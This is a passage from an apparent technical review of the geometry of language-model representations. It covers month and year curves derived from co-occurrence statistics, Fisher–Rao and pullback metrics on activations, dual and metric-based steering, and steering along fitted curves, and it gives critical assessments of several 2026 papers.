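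Karkada and colleagues derived the resulting shape for calendar years. It is an open curve whose coordinates are again waves, but the waves don't fit a whole number of times into the range. The theory predicts that a linear probe can still read the year accurately from this curve, because the slowest wave rises over most of the range and so gives a rough measure of the year, which the faster waves correct. For a concept with one coordinate, Karkada and colleagues proved that the probe's squared error falls at least as fast as 1/r, where r is the number of components the probe can use.

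The exponential curve doesn't quite fit Modell and colleagues' assumptions. On a smooth curve, doubling a short interval should roughly quadruple the squared distance. In the twelve-month example, the squared distance is 1 for months one apart and only 1.5 for months two apart. With only the first circle kept, it rises by a factor of 3.7. A representation may therefore look like a smooth curve in its leading components but be quite jagged when all components are included. This could be one reason Modell and colleagues had to reduce their text embeddings to a few dimensions.

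### Deleting the evidence about months

The circle depends on more than how often months appear near each other. Karkada and colleagues set the matrix entry for every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words and 1,000-dimensional vectors, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products came close to the original entries.

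Other words supply the missing information. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Adding just ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months recovered the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not. Karkada and colleagues also proved that when many words depend on the season, changing the few matrix entries that involve only months hardly affects the leading eigenvectors.

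This recovery depends on compression. The theory implies that vectors with enough dimensions to match every entry of the matrix would reproduce the zeros left by the deletion, and the circle would disappear.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that the circle depends on compression even when the data is intact. They trained a small network to compress and reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. With 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle. As they added dimensions, the months moved to right angles with one another and the circle faded. The first ten Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement for longer.

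These results suggest that overlap between features in superposition can help the network, whereas the usual picture treats it as noise to suppress. "December" has a vector close to that of "Christmas", so when "December" appears, it helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". If all twelve months appear, their contributions almost cancel, which keeps the network from reconstructing "Christmas" when it is absent. Prieto and colleagues found more of this structure in networks with few dimensions and in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

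Prieto and colleagues also showed that a shape can arise without any such correlations. They trained a network to say where one American city lies relative to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no pair occurred together more often than any other. The network still learned a map, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Removing the directions that encode the coordinates cut accuracy from 98% to 22%. Here the map comes from the task, because subtracting coordinates is an easy way to get the answer. They therefore suggest checking whether a shape matches the co-occurrence data before deciding where it came from.

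### How much carries over to transformers

A word embedding model has one vector per word, but a transformer computes a new activation in every context. Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with activations from Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The activations for months formed the predicted loop, and those for years formed the predicted open curve. For US states, the leading components varied smoothly across the map, as the theory predicts when co-occurrence depends on distance. The comparison is mostly visual, so it supports the general shape better than the exact proportions.

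Some of the mismatches have clear causes:

- **Ambiguous words:** "May" is also a verb, so it sits out of place when the prompt is just the month. With the longer prompt, it moves towards its place on the loop as the activation passes through the layers.
- **Tokens:** Gemma splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. One of the leading components for states mainly separates names with two tokens from the rest.
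- **Uneven history:** in the word embeddings, the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them.

The theory also assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of its eigenvalues in the Wikipedia data are negative. Karkada and colleagues say this is why they usually mispredict the overall size of the waves, although they predict the relative sizes and frequencies correctly.

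Storan and colleagues extended the theorem to other symmetries, including rotations of a sphere. If the co-occurrence of two stars depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the predicted coordinates are spherical harmonics, the sphere's version of sines and cosines. These harmonics come in groups of three, five, seven and so on, and the first three alone give an ordinary sphere. Storan and colleagues found the groups in the predicted order in five of seven large language models. They also built word vectors from four astronomy books, which placed objects near their true positions with an average cosine of 0.55. This match is loose but within the range they expected from so little text.

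They also predicted the arrangement of chords in ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences, with an average cosine of 0.91. But they estimated the statistics from ChordBERT's own activations instead of from the music, so this comparison tests whether the activations have the symmetry, but not whether the symmetry came from the data.

Co-occurrence alone can't explain shapes that depend on the task. For example, Tiblias and colleagues saw a circle change to clusters within a question about seasons, even though the statistics of the date words stayed the same. Haiku's character count is even harder to explain this way, because a model never receives "42 characters since the last newline" as a token, so the count has no row in the co-occurrence matrix. The task, which created the shape of the city map, probably explains Haiku's curve better than co-occurrence does.

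## Measuring distance by effect on the output

The distances so far have mostly been Euclidean or based on one fixed inner product, and neither reflects how sensitive the model's output is to changes at a particular point. The most fully differential-geometric proposal instead measures distance by the effect on the output, so two activations are close if they lead to similar next-token probabilities.

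### From probabilities to a sphere

The usual way to compare two sets of probabilities p and q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

where the sum runs over the tokens w. It is the average extra surprise, in units called nats, for someone who expects q when the tokens actually follow p. Suppose p gives "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" a probability of 0.5 each, while q gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then D(p‖q) is 0.51 but D(q‖p) is 0.37, so the KL divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

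The Hellinger distance is symmetric. You take the square root of every probability and measure the straight line between the two resulting vectors (some authors also divide by √2):

‖√p − √q‖ = √(2 − 2 Σ √(p(w)q(w)))

In the example this is 0.46. The squares of the roots add up to one, so every prediction is a point on a sphere of radius 1, and the Hellinger distance is the length of a chord. The Fisher–Rao distance follows the surface of the sphere instead. By convention it is twice the arc,

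d(p, q) = 2 arccos Σ √(p(w)q(w))

which gives 0.93. When two predictions are similar, the KL divergence is about ½d² in either direction. Even in this example, ½d² is 0.43, between the two KL values.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, justifies using the Fisher–Rao metric with Chentsov's theorem. Suppose you split "Tuesday" into two tokens and toss a coin each time to choose between them. The coin carries no information about the text, so the distance between two predictions shouldn't change. According to the theorem, the Fisher–Rao metric is the only Riemannian metric on probabilities, apart from an overall scale, that stays the same under all changes of this kind. But the theorem applies only to probabilities, so it doesn't determine a metric on activations or justify using the next token rather than, say, the whole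 answer.

With three or more tokens, this metric is intrinsically curved. Three predictions, each certain of a different token ("Monday", "Tuesday" or "Wednesday"), are the corners of the triangle with three right angles, and each pair is π, or about 3.14, apart. A prediction split evenly between "Monday" and "Wednesday" is also 3.14 from "Tuesday". In a flat triangle with the same sides, that distance would be only 2.72, so no flat map of the predictions can preserve all these distances.

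### Why one ruler doesn't fit

Two tokens are enough to show why the metric has to vary from place to place. Let z be the difference between their logits, so that the first token has the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a small step δ in z,

D ≈ ½ p(1 − p) δ²

The table gives the effect of a step of 0.1 from three starting points.

| Logit difference | Probability of the first token | KL divergence (nats) | Fisher–Rao length |
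|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00125 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.00052 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.00009 | 0.013 |

The same step affects the output about 14 times as much at even odds as when the model is already 98% sure. A fixed inner product gives the step the same length everywhere, so it can't match the effects in all three rows. The line of logit differences is infinite, but its total Fisher–Rao length is only 3.14.

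The length of a fixed step in z varies, but the space has no intrinsic curvature. If you label each prediction by 2 arcsin √p instead of z, equal steps in the label have equal lengths. No relabelling can achieve this for predictions over three tokens.

### Carrying the ruler back through the network

To get a metric on activations, start at the last layer. Let h be the last activation, u(w) the unembedding vector of token w, and A(h) the logarithm of the softmax total, log Σ exp(h·u(w)). The gradient of A is the average unembedding vector,

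φ(h) = Σ P(w) u(w)

where P(w) is the model's current probability for w. Substituting the softmax formula into the KL divergence gives

D(P_h ‖ P_{h+δ}) = A(h + δ) − A(h) − φ(h)·δ

The last two terms cancel the constant and linear parts of A(h + δ), so for a small δ only the quadratic part remains:

D ≈ ½ δᵀHδ, where H = Σ P(w) (u(w) − φ)(u(w) − φ)ᵀ

H is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability. The fixed causal inner product also comes from a covariance matrix, but one that weights every token in the vocabulary equally.

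Now take an activation x at an earlier layer. The remaining layers turn x into h, and their Jacobian J is the matrix that predicts how a small change in x changes h. A step δ in x moves h by about Jδ. Putting this into the formula for the last layer gives

D ≈ ½ (Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ) = ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ

G is the pullback metric. An invertible change of coordinates at the earlier layer changes δ and J in ways that cancel, so the length of a step under G stays the same, though its Euclidean length can change.

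For example, suppose there are two tokens, whose unembedding vectors differ by (1, 0), and the later layers send (a, b) to (a + 2b, b). A step of (2, −1) at the earlier layer becomes (0, −1) at the last layer. This leaves the logit difference unchanged, so the step has length zero under G.

A step can have little or no length under G for two reasons. The later layers may remove its effect, or the effect may reach the last layer but add the same amount to the logit of every plausible token. G is therefore not quite a Riemannian metric, which must give every nonzero step a positive length.

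*FishBack* (2026), by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, measured how uneven G is in real models. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the effective number of directions in G was about 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, it was 3 to 6 out of 4,096, although that estimate covers only the 50 strongest directions. Treating all directions as equal is therefore a poor approximation to their effect on the next token.

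### Two kinds of straight line

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) covers only the last layer, where a prediction can be described either by the activation h (the primal coordinates) or by the average unembedding vector φ(h) (the dual coordinates). A straight line in h is called an e-geodesic, and a straight line in φ is called an m-geodesic. Neither is generally the shortest path between two activations under the Fisher–Rao metric.

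Suppose a context about France and a context about Germany give three possible next tokens the probabilities in the first two rows below. The other rows show the midpoint of each kind of path.

| Prediction | "Paris" | "the" | "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context about France | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Context about Germany | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Midpoint of the e-geodesic | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
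| Midpoint of the shortest Fisher–Rao path | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Midpoint of the m-geodesic | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Averaging the activations averages the logits, which works like AND because a token keeps a high probability only if it is likely in both contexts. Averaging the dual coordinates mixes the two predictions, which works like OR because a token can be likely in just one context and still have substantial probability. A real model usually can't produce the exact mixture, because it has far more tokens than dimensions. The m-geodesic instead gives the prediction with the same average unembedding vector as the mixture.

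Park and colleagues saw both patterns in a language model and in MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with images. Halfway along the e-geodesic between "a black dog" and "a white dog", a picture of a black-and-white dog became much more probable than at either end. They conclude that a flat geometry can't capture the meaning of these representations. The experiment supports the narrower claim that one set of straight lines isn't enough, since each path is straight in its own coordinates.

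### Steering in the dual coordinates

A common way to steer is to add a probe vector β to the activation h, despite the mismatch between probes and displacements. Park and colleagues point out that β is the same kind of object as an unembedding vector, because both turn an activation into a number. It can therefore be added to φ, which is an average of unembedding vectors:

φ(h_new) = φ(h) + tβ

They call this dual steering and proved that it is optimal in a particular sense. Fix a target value c for the probe, and look among all activations with β·h = c for the one whose prediction has the smallest KL divergence from the original. At that minimum, no small move v within the set can improve the result, which means

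(φ(h_new) − φ(h))·v = 0 for every v with β·v = 0

The change in φ must then be a multiple of β. This part of the theorem assumes that a minimum exists, but it holds even if β is a bad probe.

Showing that steering leaves other concepts alone requires two stronger assumptions. The probe must give the correct probability of the concept at every activation, and every pair of words that differ by the concept must split their combined probability in the same proportion. For gender in the context "He is my", if "mother" has 30% of the combined probability of "father" and "mother", then "aunt" must have 30% of the combined probability of "uncle" and "aunt". This condition does not apply to neutral words such as "friend". Under these assumptions, the KL divergence splits into a part that depends on gender and a part that depends on everything else. Fixing the probe's value fixes the gender part,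 so dual steering minimises the rest.

In practice you can't simply add β, because φ is an average and has to stay within the region that the unembedding vectors enclose. If the model considers only "father" and "uncle", there is no small step towards "mother" in the dual coordinates. Park and colleagues therefore take many small steps, each in the direction

(H + αI)⁻¹β

where I is the identity matrix and α is a small constant that keeps the inverse well behaved. They recompute H after each step.

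Experiments compared dual steering with ordinary steering on Gemma-3-4B, for changes of verb form and from English to French, and on MetaCLIP-2, for changes of objects and colours. One Gemma prompt ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the aim was to change the next verb to the third person. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains", while ordinary steering moved a lot of it to the unrelated word "to" along the way. When ordinary steering changed cat to dog in MetaCLIP-2, starting from the caption "a photo of one cat", an image containing both animals was temporarily the top result. Across the concepts tested, dual steering usually preserved the other probabilities and their ranking better than ordinary steering did.

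The probe assumption wasn't strictly true. At a given probe value, dual steering typically produced a lower probability of the concept than ordinary text did. The gap between the methods was also smaller when the steering vector was a difference between average activations. That vector is already a displacement, so adding it to an activation involves no mismatch. More importantly, Park and colleagues compared dual steering only with Euclidean steering. Without the causal inner product as a baseline, you can't tell how much of the improvement requires a metric that changes from point to point.

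### Steering in the middle layers

Researchers usually steer in the middle of a network, where the last-layer theorem doesn't apply. Wang and colleagues use the pullback metric there. First they carry the probe back to the earlier layer as q = Jᵀβ, and then they look for the cheapest step that changes the concept by a given amount ρ:

minimise ½ δᵀGδ, subject to q·δ = ρ

The solution is a multiple of G⁻¹q, or of (G + αI)⁻¹q when G isn't invertible. For example, suppose G is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, q is (1, 1) and ρ is 1. The Euclidean solution is (0.5, 0.5), which changes the output by 0.126 nats. The best solution is about (0.01, 0.99), which changes it by 0.005 nats, about 1/25 as much. If q were (1, 0), both methods would give the same step. The advantage therefore depends on how uneven G is and on whether q has components both in directions that affect the output strongly and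 in directions that affect it weakly.

Wang and colleagues tested three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs", in natural web text. They steered each prompt until the new form had a set share of the probability, between 30% and 90%, then measured how much the predictions for all other words changed. The table gives the median KL divergence of each alternative divided by FishBack's, so FishBack did better where the value is above 1. CAA and ActAdd are standard methods that add a difference between contrasting activations.

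| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| FishBack's procedure with a Euclidean metric | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| The best standard method for each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The third row is the best test of the geometry because only the metric changes. The improvement is modest and varies a lot. CAA did better than FishBack in about 30% of cases in each model. The results for the two larger models leave out their deepest tested layers, about three quarters of the way through. At those layers, the advantage over the Euclidean version was no longer statistically significant, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the metric being less uneven there.

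The tested steps also differ slightly from those in the theorem. The exact solution sometimes made such slow progress on the concept that Wang and colleagues fixed the share of each step that points along q and used the metric only for the remainder.

Picozzi tested the formula more directly by applying small changes δ to activations in 11 models and comparing the resulting KL divergence with ½δᵀGδ. Over 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The ratio must approach 1 as the changes shrink, so this mainly confirms that the calculation works and that changes of a usable size are small enough for the formula to hold.

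His prediction of the advantage over Euclidean steering is more informative. Before any intervention, he computed the ratio as in the example with G and q above, then compared it with 3,515 measurements. The median measured advantage was 0.967 times the predicted one. When he recomputed the direction after every step, the metric-based paths accumulated 11 to 127 times less KL divergence than the Euclidean ones. This improvement is far larger than the one in FishBack, perhaps because Picozzi added up the quantity that his method minimises at each step, whereas Wang and colleagues measured only the effect on other words at the end.

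The metric can also help judge dictionary features. Picozzi ran 303 ablations in Pythia-410M, each switching off a single SAE feature. The change in the output predicted by the metric had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual change, compared with 0.896 for the feature's activation strength. An active feature may have very little effect on the output, and researchers can use the metric to identify such features without running each ablation.

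### Comparing models without matching their coordinates

Two models usually have different dimensions and different tokens, so you can't compare their activations directly. Picozzi instead gave ten models the same 200 beginnings of sentences. For each model, he computed the Fisher–Rao distance between its predictions for every pair. He then checked whether sorting the pairs by distance gave the same order in different models.

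The models had between 70 million and 7 billion parameters and included transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88. Using the cosine distance between activations instead lowered it to 0.62 for the middle layers and 0.61 for the last. Controlling for either shared spelling or simple word statistics left at least 98% of the agreement.

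You'd expect models that have all learned to predict similar text to agree closely. Picozzi makes this argument himself and supports it with a controlled experiment in which he trained three kinds of network on pairs of artificial languages with known probabilities. Changing the language changed the output geometry by almost exactly the predicted amount, while changing the kind of network hardly affected it.

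The result is useful for comparing models' behaviour without the arbitrary coordinates that affect other comparisons. A classifier trained to recognise eight topics from one model's output distances was 66% accurate on another model, compared with 72% on the original and 12.5% for guessing. But two models can have similar output distances and still compute their predictions differently. For example, one could store the days of the week on a circle and another in seven separate directions, even if their predictions matched.

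### Curvature tensors for the space of meanings

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) is more ambitious. Mabrok assumes that all the activations a model can produce at a given layer lie on one smooth manifold, and he measures distance on it with the pullback of the Fisher–Rao metric. He then defines geodesics and the Riemann curvature tensor, which describes the manifold's intrinsic curvature in every direction. He proposes adding up the curvature over a region to measure its "semantic complexity", and suggests that curvature should be high near words with several meanings.

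The experiments don't measure that curvature. In six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, Mabrok measured how far neighbouring activations lie from a flat plane and how much that plane turns from one point to the next. Both quantities reflect extrinsic curvature, which even a cylinder has, although it is intrinsically flat.

Measuring the tensor would be very hard. Mabrok estimates that the manifold has about 20 dimensions in the middle layers. In 20 dimensions, the tensor has 13,300 independent components at every point, but he collected only about 1,800 activations per layer.

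His best-supported prediction concerns the "expressibility gap", the share of the manifold where the two highest logits differ by less than some threshold ε. He proved that this share should grow in proportion to ε for small ε. A log-log plot of the share against ε should then have a slope of 1, and the measured slopes were between 0.87 and 1.12. He estimated the share by counting the token positions whose top two logits were that close. Almost any smooth distribution of these differences that includes values near zero would give the same slope, even with no manifold involved, so the match is very weak evidence for the geometry.

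### Averaging matrices instead of vectors

Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, use a different pullback construction to classify sentences. The simplest way to turn a sentence into one vector is to average the activations of its tokens, which discards how they vary. Their alternative has four steps:

1. Train a small network, the encoder, to compress activations from layer 9 of BERT, an older language model, into 64 numbers.
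2. At each token, use the encoder's Jacobian to compute a 64 × 64 matrix that describes how the encoder stretches nearby activations.
3. Average the matrices with the Fréchet mean, which is the matrix with the smallest total squared distance to all of them under a Riemannian metric on matrices.
4. Train an ordinary linear classifier on the result.

The metric comes from the separate encoder, not from BERT's predictions, so these distances don't measure an effect on the output. Konior and colleagues acknowledge that "pullback metric" is a loose name for their matrix.

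They tested the method on judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether a commonsense claim is true (CREAK) and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). The table gives the AUC for each task.

| Method | CoLA | CREAK | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.731 | 0.646 | 0.591 |
| Matrices from a random, untrained encoder | 0.760 | 0.667 | 0.615 |
| Matrices from the trained encoder | 0.782 | 0.685 | 0.632 |

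A random encoder, which has learned nothing about BERT, gives a little over half of the improvement on each task. Konior and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from the way they combine the matrices and not from a learned manifold. They are convincing about the manifold, but to test whether the way of combining matters, they would need to average the same matrices entry by entry, and none of their three ablations does this. The improvement could come from the matrices themselves, which are nonlinear functions of each token's activation, rather than from the Fréchet mean.

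The method also stayed at chance (AUC 0.507) on claims whose wording gives no clue to whether they are true. This suggests that it isn't simply better at finding patterns in noise. The curvature in the procedure is a property of the space of 64 × 64 matrices and would be there whatever the model had learned.

### Which results needed curvature?

None of the successful predictions above depends on intrinsic curvature. Predicting the KL divergence of a small step, or finding the step that minimizes it, requires only an inner product at a single point. The comparison between models depends only on the order of the distances. Hellinger distance (the chord) and Fisher–Rao distance (the arc) both shrink as Σ √(p(w)q(w)) grows, so they put any list of pairs in the same order. Using Hellinger distance instead of Fisher–Rao would therefore have given the same correlation of 0.88.

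Longer steering paths might need a metric that changes along the way, but the evidence is mixed. In the two larger models, Wang and colleagues kept the Jacobian from the starting point and updated only H and q. Recomputing the Jacobian at every step took about 30 times as long and gave less accurate results because of estimation errors. Picozzi averaged the metric over four reference prompts to find one steering vector for many prompts. This vector had the intended average effect on new prompts in all 24 settings he tried. At equal strength, it disturbed the continuations of the reference prompts about 3 to 6 times less than a Euclidean steering vector did. The averaged metric is a fixed inner product, so linear algebra with a well-chosen inner product seems to be enough for some purposes.

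Even if a changing metric were necessary, that wouldn't establish intrinsic curvature, as the two-token case shows. You would need a prediction that no flat map could reproduce. You could try comparing the distances between several contexts with the size of a steering effect not used to fit the metric. The triangle of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday shows that the space of predictions is curved, but I know of no steering result that depends on this curvature.

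### Small steps and a single token

The formula ½δᵀGδ is a local approximation. As Picozzi increased the size of his interventions in three stages, the measured advantage over Euclidean steering fell from 92% of the predicted value to 86% and then 76%. The predicted best direction seems to stay accurate over larger steps than the predicted cost does. In a small artificial model, Wang and colleagues took steps far beyond the range in which they could guarantee the cost formula, and the predicted direction still had a cosine of at least 0.997 with the exact optimum.

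Because G assigns zero length to some directions, it needs an added constant term, αI, to be invertible. This term is a Euclidean inner product, so it brings back the dependence on coordinates. Picozzi confirmed that the steering direction survives a change of coordinates if you transform this term too, but changes substantially if you reset it to the identity. In an 8-billion-parameter model, G effectively measures only a handful of directions, and the added term affects almost all the others. G also contains no information about where natural activations lie, so a step that is short under G may end off the manifold.

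Building the full Jacobian at every step takes too much computation for an activation with 4,096 dimensions. Wang and colleagues instead use an approximation that needs the equivalent of about 280 partial runs of the model for each prompt, plus about two more for each of 30 steps. Once you have computed a fixed vector, adding it needs no extra runs.

The main limitation of all these metrics is that they use only the next token. When the model is almost certain of that token, H is close to zero, so the metrics assign almost no distance between nearly all activations, even if those activations contain different information about the topic or speaker that will matter a sentence later. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's curve for line width appears at the newline token but affects the output many tokens later, so a metric based on the token right after the newline could miss most of its effect.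 You could use the probabilities of longer continuations instead, but the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length, so you would have to estimate the metric from samples.

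## Steering along a line or along a curve

Ordinary steering, along a straight line, often works but can fail. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, cite studies in which one vector worked well on some inputs and badly on others, or pushed the model's behaviour the wrong way. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, also mention less fluent text and unwanted side effects. They suggest that these problems arise because activations lie on curves, so a straight path leaves the region that the model normally uses. If that is right, steering along the curve should work better.

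### Fifty steps from Monday to Thursday

Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of question whose answers have a natural order. The questions asked for the day some days after Monday, the month some months after January, the letter one or two places after M, or the age of someone a few years older than Alice. The procedure uses the activation at the prompt's last token in layer 28, near the end of the network:

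1. Reduce the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA, and average those that share a correct answer.
2. Fit a cubic spline through these averages. It forms a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open curve for letters and ages.
3. Do the same for the outputs. Average the probabilities of the possible answers, with one extra entry for all other tokens, and take square roots so that straight-line distances become Hellinger distances. Then fit a second spline.
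4. Pick two answers and move the activation from one average to the other in 50 steps, recording the output at each step.

If the averages are h₀ and h₁, the two routes are

- line: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁
- curve: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

where t runs from 0 to 1, s(u) is the point on the spline with coordinate u, and u₀ and u₁ are the coordinates of the two averages.

Before steering, the researchers checked whether distances between activations matched distances along the output curve. After steering, they measured how far the outputs strayed from that curve by summing −log Σ √(p(w)q(w)) over all steps, where p is the output at each step and q is the nearest point on the curve.

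| Task | Distance match, along the curve | Distance match, straight line | Deviation, steering along the curve | Deviation, steering along the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The matches between distances are correlations. On average, the deviation was about 2.8 times lower for steering along the curve than along a straight line. Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the probability through Tuesday and Wednesday. On straight paths, the probability jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the midpoint of these paths, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer.

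### Why the probability jumps

A flat circle wouldn't produce these jumps. Suppose the later layers score each day by the dot product of the activation with that day's vector. The table gives the scores at the midpoint between Monday and Thursday for the ideal weekday circle and for a model that stores the days in directions at right angles to each other.

| Arrangement | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
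|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat circle | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Separate directions | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

If the days lie on a circle, the straight path from Monday to Thursday still passes through Tuesday and Wednesday in order, but with lower scores. If each day has its own direction, which is about as linear as a representation can be, you'd expect teleportation, where the probability jumps from Monday to Thursday. Teleportation also counts against the disc that Olah's definition of linearity predicts, at least for the answer in this late layer. Engels and colleagues found something closer to a disc in Mistral, but they looked in an early layer, at the token that names the starting day.

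The distances also suggest that Llama's loops bend through many more than two dimensions. On a flat circle, chord and arc lengths have a correlation of about 0.98, but Llama's straight-line correlations are 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months. The answers aren't fully separate either, because then they would all be equally far apart and there would be no straight-line correlation.

This makes the high correlations along the curve less impressive. If seven days lie in seven orthogonal directions, a path can be drawn through them in any order, and the distance along it between two days grows with the number of stops. If the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer for each day, the output distributions are also equally far apart, and distances along their path grow the same way. The two sets of distances would then match almost perfectly even if the days were shuffled. The 0.999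 correlation for ages may partly reflect this effect, and repeating the analysis with shuffled ages would show how much. The effect is less of a concern for the weekday and month results, because the researchers took each answer's position on the loop from the first two principal components instead of from the calendar.

### Does the score favour the curve?

The curve in activation space passes through the average activation for every answer along the way, and the score measures distance to a curve through the average outputs for the same answers. A path through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday therefore gets a good score almost automatically.

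The score can also rate a natural output as unnatural. If the model's averages are sharp, an output of 50% Monday and 50% Thursday is 0.35 from the curve, while one of 50% Monday and 50% Tuesday is almost on it. Yet an even split between Monday and Thursday would be natural after "The meeting is on either Monday or Thursday, probably".

Besides the route, the methods differ in how much of the activation they replace. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation when steering along the line, but only the 64 principal components when steering along the curve. Some of the curve's advantage may come from keeping the rest of the prompt's own activation.

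They also ran the test in reverse, which avoids part of this problem. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started from the straight line and had no access to the activation curve, but it moved towards that curve. The resulting paths were scored with a version of R² that measures closeness to the activation curve. They scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, while straight lines scored between 0.23 and 0.42.

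This is better evidence than the deviation scores, because many different activations could in principle produce the same outputs. But the measure ignores any deviation perpendicular to the directions the curve spans. The target outputs also include Tuesday and Wednesday, so the search may only have recovered the activations for those days. A chain of straight segments from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday might do just as well as the spline. On the ideal circle, such a chain is never more than 0.10 from the arc. Comparing the two would show whether the smooth curve between days matters or only the order of the days.

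### Three metrics for three kinds of steering

Wurgaft and colleagues propose treating every steering method as a search for the shortest path between two activations. The methods differ only in the metric G:

- **Flat:** G = I, the identity matrix. Shortest paths are straight lines, as in ordinary steering.
- **Density:** G(h) = I / (αρ(h) + β), where ρ(h) is high where natural activations are common and α and β are positive constants. Steps through empty regions are expensive, so the shortest path should follow the data.
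- **Pullback:** G(h) = JᵀgJ + εI, where J is the Jacobian of the map from activations to outputs, g is a metric on the outputs and ε is a small constant. Shortest paths are those along which the output changes least in total.

This is an elegant way to organise the methods, but the experiments don't test it directly. The researchers interpolated along splines, and in the reverse test they matched an output path they had chosen in advance. They didn't estimate a density or solve for its geodesics.

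Whether a density geodesic would follow the curve depends on the constants α and β. Suppose ρ is 1 on the ideal weekday circle and 0 everywhere else, and α + β = 1. Each unit of distance then has weight 1 on the circle and 1/√β off it. From Monday to Thursday, the weighted length is 2.69 along the arc and 1.95/√β along the chord, so the arc is shorter only if β is below about 0.53. If the days instead form seven tight clusters, the arc between them is also empty, and the chord is shorter. Gupta and colleagues' evidence for separate weekday states in Llama makes such clusters a realistic possibility.

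### Words on a grid

Concepts with two coordinates are a harder test. Wurgaft and colleagues used arrangements that the model could only have learned from the prompt. They assigned ordinary nouns such as "film" and "rain" to positions on a 5 × 5 grid or a 9 × 9 cylinder, then gave Llama a random walk of 2,048 words in which each word was a neighbour of the previous one. After enough context, the model mostly predicts valid neighbours, and its activations form a surface that resembles the grid or cylinder.

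The researchers fitted surfaces to the activations and the outputs using each word's known coordinates. Distances along the two surfaces had a correlation of 0.99 for both the grid and the cylinder. For straight-line distances, the correlation was 0.90 on the grid and 0.81 on the cylinder. Moving along one coordinate of the activation surface moved the prediction along a single row of the grid, while straight paths again made it jump. Word co-occurrence in ordinary text can't explain this arrangement, because "film" and "rain" have no fixed places on a grid there.

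Unlike the single curves, a surface can have intrinsic curvature. The activation surface for the grid is roughly half a sphere, so it would have been a good place to look for intrinsic curvature. But even these results don't test geodesics, because the researchers measured distances along straight lines in grid coordinates, which needn't be the shortest paths on a bent surface.

They also found a second dimension in the weekday task. In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, they grouped the weekday activations by how many days the question asked the model to add. Each group formed a circle, and the circles together formed a shape like a bent cylinder. Steering around the circles for larger numbers kept the days in order but left the model less certain of each day.

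The researchers also tested steering outside language, on a small network they trained to predict video frames of a car climbing out of a valley. Steering along a curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering along a straight line made it blur and then jump. The frames are convincing, but the reported distance correlation of 0.99 is not, because the researchers computed this model's "output" probabilities from the activation's distance to points on the activation curve itself, which guaranteed some agreement.

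### Changing a mean without changing the spread

Another test of steering is whether it changes something it should leave unchanged. *The Shape of Beliefs* gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities show its estimate of the whole distribution. After about 100 numbers, these probabilities closely match the true distribution. When the standard deviation is fixed at 100 and the mean varies from 300 to 700, the activations lie on a curve.

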